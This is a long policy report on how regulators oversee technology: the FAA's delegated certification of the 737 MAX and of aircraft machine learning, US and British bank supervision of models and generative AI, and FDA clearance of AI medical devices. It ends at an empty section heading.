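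In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail about four times as far each time it activated, and so that it worked at low speeds as well as high ones. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements did not. The training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

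The FAA's problem was therefore only partly a lack of expertise. Some of its staff had information that did not reach the colleagues who needed it. The House committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency told pilots how to respond to the malfunction but let the aircraft keep flying.

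The committee blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, a "culture of concealment" and conflicted representation among the report's main themes. Conflicted representation meant that Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA did not always do so. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee thought this made matters worse, because a system in which a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months needed repair.

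### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tried to correct what had gone wrong with the MAX. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve each member of a company's delegated unit, and it must review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings that depend on those assumptions. The law also prohibits managers from interfering with employees who act for the FAA.

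The law also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. According to FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, the panel included members from NASA, unions, airlines and manufacturers, and reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganized its delegated unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members, for example through their pay.

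The FAA did more of the work itself on the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, which it approved in August 2026 after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, and that it required changes to the flight-control software. Such scrutiny takes time, and there is now political pressure to move faster. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy complained about long approval times and cited international competition.

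The FAA has also let Boeing resume a different task, issuing the airworthiness certificates that confirm an individual aircraft is safe to operate. It had stopped the company from doing this for the MAX after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA found that production quality was comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own, and in July 2026 it returned the whole task to Boeing.

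Few regulators have compared delegated and official checks so directly, and the result favors delegation. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and they were checking finished aircraft against a design the FAA had already approved. The comparison therefore reveals little about whether Boeing would report a weakness in a new design if that would cost it sales.

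The long-run safety record also supports delegation, up to a point. The FAA and its predecessor have relied on company engineers for most of the modern history of air travel, and flying became far safer in that time. No American passenger airline had a major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, though that figure leaves out the two MAX crashes because they happened abroad. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also made flying safer, so nobody can say how much delegated certification contributed. Still, the record makes it hard to argue that delegation is generally unsafe. For most findings, such as whether a wing is strong enough, a manufacturer has nearly as much interest in the right answer as the FAA does. With MCAS, however, a frank description could have cost Boeing a great deal of money, and the FAA had no independent assessment to compare with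 the one it received.

### Why a neural network breaks the chain

Machine learning makes an independent assessment harder because it undermines the method engineers normally use to show that aircraft software is safe. That method is set out in DO-178C, a standard written by an international committee and accepted by both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It begins with written requirements, for example that a warning must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Programmers write code for each requirement and record the connection, so that an inspector can trace any requirement to its code and any line of code back to its requirement.

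The engineers then test the software against each requirement and measure how much of the code ran during the tests. If some lines never ran, either a test is missing or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

Training a neural network adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match a set of examples. No particular weight stands for the landing gear or the 500-foot limit, so an inspector cannot trace the requirement to specific weights as they could to lines of code. Measuring how much of the network ran during a test doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron plays some part in processing every input, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. That test would reveal almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs.

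These three engineers work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in getting such software approved, but regulators describe the difficulty similarly. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a learning system's behavior may be hard to describe fully through requirements, and that nobody can judge the model separately from its training data. Engineers have to rely more on statistics, showing that the data cover the conditions the aircraft will meet and measuring errors on examples the network has not seen. They then face the same difficulty NHTSA had with the school bus, because no set of tests covers every situation.

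Even for ordinary software, traceability can show that a program meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are safe. Perfect tracing would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because MCAS was designed to rely on one sensor.

### The FAA begins with a low-risk case

The FAA had deep experience with aircraft software but came late to machine learning. It hired a chief scientist for AI in June 2022, after an advisory committee urged it to start work on the subject (Pham 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). Two years later, it published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which The Air Current noted was more than four years after EASA's first roadmap. The FAA acknowledged that aviation had no method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*.

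The roadmap contains seven principles and no detailed certification rules. The FAA plans to use existing procedures wherever they work, start with low-risk uses and rely on industry consensus standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in flight, and will at first consider only learned AI. Another principle is to avoid treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the designers. The FAA called the 2024 text a living document but does not appear to have published a second version.

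In the meantime the agency works case by case. Its first notable case was a small neural network, built by Collins, that recommends a cruising altitude and replaces a calculation that needed more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on what evidence would show compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the FAA did not relax its standards even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

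Starting this way lets officials learn at little risk to passengers, but they will learn little from an altitude adviser about networks that might one day steer the aircraft. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and that it would be directly involved in AI projects because of their "novel or unusual nature". Company delegates would therefore not handle these projects alone, which is a sensible precaution after MCAS, but the FAA has only recently begun to recruit the specialists this requires.

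### An industry standard that keeps slipping

The FAA and EASA both expect to rely on a machine learning standard that a committee has been working on since 2019. SAE, the engineering society that wrote the driving automation levels, runs the committee with EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body. The committee's members come from industry, universities and the regulators. The two chairs on the European side work for Airbus, which makes aircraft, and Thales, which makes avionics.

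The standard is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. It describes how a developer should define what a model must do, manage the training data, train and test the model, and check that it still performs as expected on the aircraft's computers. The committee told the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) that the first edition would cover only models that learn from labeled examples and do not change in service.

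It will also exclude the most dangerous uses. Aviation engineers grade software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The first edition goes no higher than level C, which corresponds to "major" failures. This limit is cautious, but it works only if failures are rated correctly, and Boeing rated a mistaken MCAS activation in normal flight as "major".

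Publication has been repeatedly delayed. In mid-2025, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave a target date of December 31, 2025. By August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In its April 2026 magazine, EUROCAE (2026) expected publication in the third quarter of that year. In late October, EUROCAE's web page still listed the standard as a draft, due on December 31, 2026. Supporting material, including a report on how to apply the standard to particular uses, is due in mid-2027.

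Some of the delay came from dealing with objections, so it isn't necessarily a sign of bad work. But a regulator that waits for a consensus standard has to accept the committee's pace. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants each applicant to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then prove that the installed system meets them.

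After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA has good reason to insist on measurements of the finished machine-learning model. A company can produce excellent records of a careful process and still have a dangerous product. Officials could, at least in principle, repeat the measurements themselves.

### EASA wrote its own requirements first

EASA did more of the technical thinking itself than the FAA did. It published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, when the FAA had barely begun. EASA sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 the two work together, and at Level 3 the AI may operate with little or no human intervention. Level 0 covers background analysis with no link to decisions.

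EASA also developed "learning assurance" to replace the broken link between requirements and code. An applicant must document where the data came from and how it produced each version of the model, so that an auditor can trace the model to its training rather than to lines of code. The applicant must also estimate how well the model will perform on data it has not seen, and explain the model's outputs in terms that engineers and users can use. In this guidance, EASA initially ruled out machine learning in software at levels A and B, the two most critical grades.

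The European Union's AI Act requires aviation rules to take account of its requirements for high-risk AI, a requirement the FAA did not face. EASA responded in November 2025 by proposing detailed specifications. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released another draft of its guidance, extended to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. None of this is binding yet. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments on the November proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. EASA has yet to release a second proposal, which would apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

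EASA also depends on industry. It did joint research with companies while writing its guidance, and it needs the delayed SAE and EUROCAE standard to support its rules. But because EASA has already published what it expects, it can judge the standard against its own objectives. The FAA's approach has the advantage of testing ideas on real products before fixing them in rules, while early European guidance could turn out to require the wrong evidence.

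Manufacturers want the two agencies to agree because an aircraft usually has to satisfy both. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate approvals could make machine learning too expensive to use, and recommend that each agency accept the other's findings where possible. That would avoid much duplicated work but also remove a second check. EASA relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the original MAX. After the crashes, it carried out its own review and did not let the aircraft return to service in Europe until January 2021, two months after the FAA cleared it.

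## Bank supervisors and the guidance that left out generative AI

American bank regulators were better prepared for machine learning than NHTSA or the FAA. Banks have used statistical models for decades to make lending decisions, estimate portfolio losses and flag possible fraud, and bank examiners had a common method for reviewing those models. When the regulators revised that method in April 2026, they excluded generative AI.

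Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that join its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. A fourth agency, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), oversees credit unions, which are customer-owned lenders.

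When examiners find a weakness in a bank's model, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that the bank fix it. These demands are usually private, so outsiders know much less about how supervisors treat AI than about car recalls.

### The 2011 guidance on model risk

Before the financial crisis of 2008, many banks trusted models that underestimated how often large losses would occur together. The Federal Reserve and the OCC responded in April 2011 with *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The guidance, which the FDIC adopted in 2017, defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could include expert opinion, but the output had to be quantitative.

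According to the guidance, a model can cause harm if it contains errors or if people use a sound model for something it was not built to do. The regulators wanted banks to guard against both through "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. This depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model has a reason to overlook its errors, one who does not understand the mathematics cannot find them, and one whom the lending department can ignore cannot get them corrected.

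Banks had to keep an inventory of their models and document each one well enough for an outsider to understand it. They were also supposed to review every model at least once a year and to validate purchased models as well as their own. Validation had three main parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the design, data and choice of variables make sense and have evidence behind them
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still works as intended when products, customers or markets change
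- **Outcomes analysis:** whether the model's predictions match what later happened

The bank's own employees do all this testing, much as Boeing's delegated unit did for the FAA. The examiner judges whether these validators really challenged the bank's models. The movement of staff between regulators and banks may weaken that judgment, but an examiner who returns each year can at least check the bank's earlier assurances against its losses since then.

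### Testing a credit score and a chatbot

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default within two years. To check the model's conceptual soundness, validators look at the training data and the reason for including each variable. If the model learned only from people the bank had approved, it may be unreliable for the kind of applicant the bank used to turn away. In a simple model, validators can also read the weight on each variable and spot errors, such as extra missed payments lowering the estimated risk. Newer machine-learning models are harder to read, but they still use a known list of inputs, and validators can change one input at a time to see how the score changes.

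Suppose a bank trained a model on its branch customers and then began lending through car dealers. As part of ongoing monitoring, validators can compare the new applicants' incomes and debts with those in the training data. They can also run an older model on the same applications and investigate cases where the two models give different results.

Outcomes analysis gives the clearest result. If the model assigned each of 10,000 borrowers a 3 percent chance of default, about 300 should default. If defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 35. A total of 420 would then show that the model was wrong or that conditions had changed. Defaults are not independent, since a recession causes many at once, so validators have to allow for a wider range, but they can still compare the model's predictions with what happened.

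Suppose the same bank buys a language model to answer customers' questions, and a customer asks whether paying a credit card bill two days late will end a promotional interest rate.

The check for conceptual soundness is much less useful here. The model has no short list of variables for validators to question, and its supplier may not disclose the training data. As with a neural network in an aircraft, nobody can trace the bank's late-payment terms to particular weights. Validators can inspect the parts the bank added, such as the instructions given to the model and the documents it retrieves before answering. They can then establish whether the model had access to the correct terms, but not whether it will state them correctly.

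The bank can still monitor the model in part by storing conversations, counting complaints and tracking how often customers ask for a human. However, the supplier may update the model, so last month's results may come from a different version. The model may also give different answers when a question is repeated or rephrased. Validators could compare its answers with those of a second language model, but two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

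Outcomes analysis has the most serious problem because there is no prediction to compare with a later event. A person has to judge whether the answer matches the card's terms. Complaints undercount the errors because a customer who believed a wrong answer may never find out it was wrong.

The bank can write its own test instead, with, say, 2,000 questions and agreed answers. If the model gets 20 wrong, its error rate on the test is 1 percent. At 500,000 conversations a month, that would mean 5,000 wrong answers if customers asked the same sorts of questions as the testers, but they probably won't. The error rate also counts a wrong answer about a branch's opening hours the same as a wrong answer about the deadline for disputing a fraudulent payment, which could cost a customer their savings.

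The difficulty grows if the system can act as well as answer. An agent that can refund a fee or move money may take several steps, each depending on the one before. Validating each model separately would not show how an early mistake affects the later steps.

The 2011 guidance already covered cases like these. When a bank could not use the main validation tools, the Federal Reserve wanted it to pay "even more attention" to the model's limitations and tell senior managers about them. The bank could restrict the model's uses, adjust its output or add other controls. Some banks similarly limited their use of generative AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Government Accountability Office review, representatives of one large bank said that false but convincing answers were a key reason banks avoided the technology for credit underwriting and risk management.

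Whether a chatbot counted as a model under SR 11-7 was never entirely clear, because the guidance defined models as producing quantitative estimates, and a chatbot might produce a paragraph about late payments. A footnote said that more qualitative approaches were outside the guidance but should still go through "a rigorous control process". The regulators could have resolved the ambiguity by extending the definition or writing a separate section on systems that produce text.

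### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. It also accepts that, for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. This should help with machine learning.

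Much of the rest of the guidance is looser. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with unusually complex models may also need it. They dropped the annual review and let the timing of validation depend on the model. A bank can judge a model immaterial, based on its purpose and how much business depends on it, and then do little more than list it and monitor its performance.

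That discretion could matter for AI because banks have misjudged the risk before. Between 2019 and 2023, the OCC reviewed how seven large banks used AI. According to GAO, many had satisfactory risk management, but some had classified their machine-learning models as low risk, which can mean less frequent evaluation and weaker governance. Some banks' risk assessments also did not explicitly account for AI's complexities, and the seven banks supplied little information about their efforts to check for bias. The OCC made recommendations but issued no matters requiring attention in that review.

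A footnote states that generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) are "novel and rapidly evolving" and "not within the scope of this guidance". Other forms of AI remain in scope. The footnote also says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

The agencies therefore defined the guidance's scope by type of technology rather than by what the system does. The guidance covers a neural network that scores loan applicants but not a language model that reads the same applications and recommends which to approve. The language model is harder to validate, and a mistake by either system would harm the same applicant.

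The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and a booklet on model risk from its examiners' handbook.

### How much a bank can ignore

The new guidance says that it contains no enforceable standards and that failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a smaller change than it sounds, because in 2021 the agencies had already added to their regulations a general policy against criticizing banks for departing from guidance. SR 26-2 cites those regulations and preserves the power to act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor model management.

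An examiner can still object to a badly tested chatbot, but has to connect the objection to a law or to the bank's safety. It is not enough that the bank skipped a recommended step. Examiners had acted on AI under similar limits. GAO reported that the OCC issued 17 matters requiring attention related to AI between fiscal year 2020 and May 2025, but did not give the details of each.

Regulators have since made it harder in other ways for examiners to criticize banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher standard for issuing and escalating supervisory criticism. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

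The legal status of such documents confuses even specialists. In response to a senator's request in April 2019, GAO concluded that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, so the Federal Reserve should have sent it to Congress. The act defines a rule broadly enough to include policy statements that bind nobody, so the opinion does not show that banks were legally required to follow SR 11-7. Many behaved as if they were because their examiners used it.

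### Why the agencies left it out

The agencies' stated reason for the omission was that generative and agentic AI were progressing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, according to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026). They also said they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, which suggests that they wanted to learn more before committing themselves.

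Leaving generative AI out of the guidance had some merit. Guidance written in 2023 about chatbots that only answered questions would have missed most of the problems of agents that make payments. Applying SR 11-7 mechanically could also have led banks to write hundreds of pages about a model's "theory" without learning whether it gave customers correct answers. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the new guidance for making room for responsible innovation.

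Patrick Harker, who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives a different defense in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026). He argues that examiners can check these systems with tools they already have. Their power to stop unsafe practices does not depend on the definition of a model, and laws on lending and consumer protection apply whether a person or a program makes the decision.

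Critics object that banks now have to work out the standard themselves and may learn what it is only when an examiner finds fault. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, acknowledges that the old framework fitted language models badly but argues that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results. The article suggests that a bank should be able to name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes, and expresses doubt that many could.

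The critics are right that novelty is a weak reason for excluding generative AI altogether. Independent review by competent people with the power to stop a launch would be useful for almost any system, and so would SR 11-7's advice to restrict a model nobody can validate properly. The agencies could have kept those principles for generative AI and left the details for later, but they gave their most detailed advice about the models banks already understood best.

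### The promised follow-up

In April the agencies said they would issue their joint request for information "in the near future". On July 9, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. It does not appear to have come out by early December, almost eight months after the agencies promised it. The request would only gather answers to questions, and any guidance based on those answers would take longer.

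Examiners did not wait for it and had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three leading American regulators were questioning banks about advanced models. They asked whether banks used Chinese technology, relied on AI agents for cyber defense and could control increasingly autonomous systems. These are sensible questions, but banks that hear them in private meetings learn more about what supervisors expect than banks that don't.

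State regulators published their questions before the federal agencies did. In September their umbrella group issued questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, many of them far below the $30 billion mark. Later that month a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their request with the federal agencies' decision to keep agentic AI outside their guidance.

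The closest thing to a federal follow-up came from the OCC alone. On November 4 it published a framework, which OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced, to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence". The term is misleading because it covers even ordinary customer-service chatbots. Citing a recent executive order, the OCC now uses it for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, along with their future promise.

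The framework deals mainly with the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. OCC (2026) sets out 16 components, including permitted use, human control, testing, suppliers and recovery from failures. It tells examiners to give less weight to a system's technical sophistication than to the consequences of a failure, how much power the bank has given the system and how closely people watch it. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

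This is a better way to sort systems than the one in the April guidance, which excludes simple rule-based software because it is not a "model" and generative AI because it is too new. The framework also addresses some of the problems with testing a chatbot. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that banks may adapt their validation for systems whose answers vary and for models that a supplier keeps updating. They may also monitor for rare events that could cause serious harm as well as for average performance.

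But nearly every suggestion is worded as something a bank "may" or "could" do. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. It applies only to OCC examiners, so a similar bank under the Federal Reserve or the FDIC has no equivalent document. The OCC calls it a living document and says that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a person then reviewed and approved it.

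The OCC's framework also weakens the argument that the OCC and the other agencies made in April, that the technology was out of scope because it was novel and rapidly evolving. In November, less than seven months later, the OCC still described the technology that way but wrote guidance on it, and planned regular updates to keep up with the changes.

### How the financial regulators compare

GAO spent a year and a half comparing how federal financial regulators oversee AI. Most regulators told GAO that they already had enough legal authority and relied on existing laws and ordinary examinations. The banking agencies had trained their staff in AI, formed working groups and shared what they learned with foreign supervisors. GAO also found that their guidance on models, SR 11-7, generally matched the leading practices for AI published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The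 agencies withdrew that guidance 11 months later.

A complete lack of modeling knowledge is unlikely to explain why these agencies avoided generative AI, since the contact named in the OCC's April bulletin was its chief economist. But people who understand credit models may not understand language models, and GAO's account of training courses does not show how many examiners could challenge a bank's AI engineers. Representatives of three private organizations worried instead that inexperienced examiners would burden banks with unnecessary criticism.

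Other financial regulators used circulars and enforcement actions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer finance law, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on what lenders that use complex models must tell rejected applicants. A lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, which it cannot do if it does not know why its model rejected the applicant. The bureau also brought six AI-related enforcement actions after 2020, including one against a large bank whose automated fraud detection had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices investment markets, brought at least eight AI-related actions in 2023 and 2024, including cases against firms that had exaggerated their use of AI.

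NCUA, the credit union regulator, had the weakest guidance of the group. It covered only models that estimate interest rate risk and had last been updated in 2016. Credit unions were by then using models for loan decisions, fraud detection and stress tests. NCUA referred its examiners to the other agencies' guidance as a source of good practice but did not require them to follow it.

NCUA had still found problems. It sent one credit union a letter about an AI program that approved loans instantly without steps such as checking the applicant's income. An examiner can see that this is risky without specialist guidance. A subtler fault, such as a model that works well for most members but badly for recent immigrants, would be much harder to find without a method.

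GAO recommended that NCUA write broader and more detailed guidance. NCUA generally agreed, and in March 2026 it said it had launched a web page of AI resources. The page largely directs credit unions to documents written by other bodies, including a Treasury report on AI in finance. GAO judged that the page did not provide the detailed guidance it had asked for and left the recommendation open.

The other gap is in NCUA's legal powers. The banking agencies can examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. NCUA has no such authority, even though credit unions typically have to buy AI systems because they cannot afford to build them. If hundreds of credit unions use the same faulty lending model, NCUA can ask each of them about it but cannot examine the company that made it.

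In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider closing this gap, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. NCUA's chairman told GAO that the power might reduce the quality and number of services that suppliers offer to credit unions, and create financial and operational risks. NCUA officials, however, had told GAO that their existing authority was not sufficient, citing the lack of this power.

In September 2026 all four agencies proposed new guidance on the risks of relying on outside companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). They were still taking comments in November, according to its *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Such guidance can explain how credit unions should question their suppliers, but only Congress can give NCUA the power to question those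 suppliers directly.

### Britain relies on general duties

Britain made it national policy to rely on existing regulators. In a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government decided against creating a new AI regulator or passing a general AI law. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force. In February 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April, a request much like the one Vought had sent to American agencies. The two main financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), both met the deadline.

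The FCA oversees how financial firms treat their customers, and it has said it does not plan to write rules specifically for AI. It argues that the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules and that its existing rules already cover the harm AI could cause. Under its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Another set of rules makes named senior managers personally responsible for parts of a firm's business.

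These duties fit a chatbot better than SR 11-7 did. The FCA does not have to decide whether the chatbot is a model, and a bank that misleads its customers cannot excuse itself by saying the software was new. The senior manager rules also partly provide the accountable person whom American critics want banks to name. But the duties do not set a limit on wrong answers or a method for finding them, so the bank still has to sample conversations and decide what error rate it can defend.

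Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, set out a broader definition of a model in its 2023 principles on model risk. The definition covers models with qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so it can include systems that produce text. The principles apply only to banks that have permission to calculate some of their capital requirements with their own models, and they do not solve the testing problem. Still, they give large British banks an official framework to start from, while the American agencies removed generative AI from theirs.

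The British regulators knew that firms needed help. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, 75 percent of financial firms said they were already using AI, and 46 percent said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. The FCA has since set up AI Live Testing, a program in which firms try out systems with the regulator's support. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group. The FCA learns from these trials without building its own systems, but the trials reach only a few firms, all of which volunteered.

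In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities. It also recommended stress tests based on AI failures.

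The committee also raised the issue of suppliers. Since the start of 2025, British regulators have had power over outside companies that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. These could include the large cloud and AI companies, over which NCUA has no such power, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any companies.

A week after the committee's report, the FCA announced a review of the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials. Mills was to look ahead to 2030 and beyond, including to a market where customers' own AI agents choose and buy financial products. He was to report to the FCA's board in the summer of 2026. The duties the FCA relies on assume that a firm is dealing with a person who can read a warning and make a choice. If an agent makes the choice, it is harder to tell whether the customer understood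 the product, or which company is responsible when the agent picks a bad one.

In October 2026 Anand and colleagues reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because both feared that advances in AI could seriously disrupt banks sooner than expected. A bank can prepare for that without knowing how a model works, for example by checking that it can switch the model off and still process payments the next morning.

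## The US medical device regulator and AI diagnostic software

The FDA has more power over AI products, and more scientists, than any of the agencies described so far. Unlike NHTSA and the bank supervisors, it can keep most devices that pose a real risk off the market until it has reviewed the maker's evidence. Its own staff do the review, unlike at the FAA. For most AI devices, however, they only have to decide whether the new product is as safe and effective as an older one.

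### Three routes to the market

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices are in Class II, for moderate risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Makers in every class must follow quality rules and report harm to patients. The evidence they need before they can sell a product depends on its regulatory route. The device counts below come from Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* and describe the FDA's public list in September 2026.

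| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one | 1,553 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | The device itself is reasonably safe and effective | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 21 |

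The FDA's list of authorized AI devices had 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 the year before. The agency authorized six AI devices in 2015 and 335 in 2025. About three-quarters of those on the list are for radiology, where software can learn from large archives of scans. IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA warns the list is incomplete because it relies on AI-related terms in public summaries, so a product whose summary never mentions AI could be missing.

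### Clearance by comparison

To get 510(k) clearance, a maker chooses a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and compares its own product with it. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also either work in the same way or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, but does not have to show that either device makes patients healthier.

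UpDoc, an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, is a recent example. A doctor sets up the treatment plan, and the app uses it to calculate each change in dose. The company chose an older insulin calculator called d-Nav as its predicate. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records that the two products had the same intended use, kinds of users and settings.

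The company then had to show that UpDoc's differences from d-Nav were safe. UpDoc's patients can report their blood sugar by voice or chat, while d-Nav's patients type it in. UpDoc also asks about symptoms, and if a patient reports one that the plan does not cover, it stops giving doses and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The company tested the software and its cybersecurity and checked that patients and doctors could use it without dangerous mistakes, but it did no clinical testing. The FDA (2025) received the application on September 29 and cleared the app 85 days later, on December 23, under a regulation written for lung-function calculators.

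d-Nav had also come to market through a 510(k) clearance. A predicate's own clearance may depend on a still older device, and such a chain can go back to products on sale before May 28, 1976, when the modern device law took effect. For example, a maker might compare a program that measures a tumor after a doctor has outlined it with one that only displays scans. A later program might outline the tumor itself, and the next might use a neural network to find tumors the doctor had not noticed. Each comparison might be reasonable, but the last program does a very different job from the first.

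Such chains connect some AI devices to much simpler products. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that traced a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) to devices without AI. A chain can also include a product that turned out to be faulty, because FDA rules do not prevent a maker from using a voluntarily recalled device as its predicate (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*).

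### Approving updates in advance

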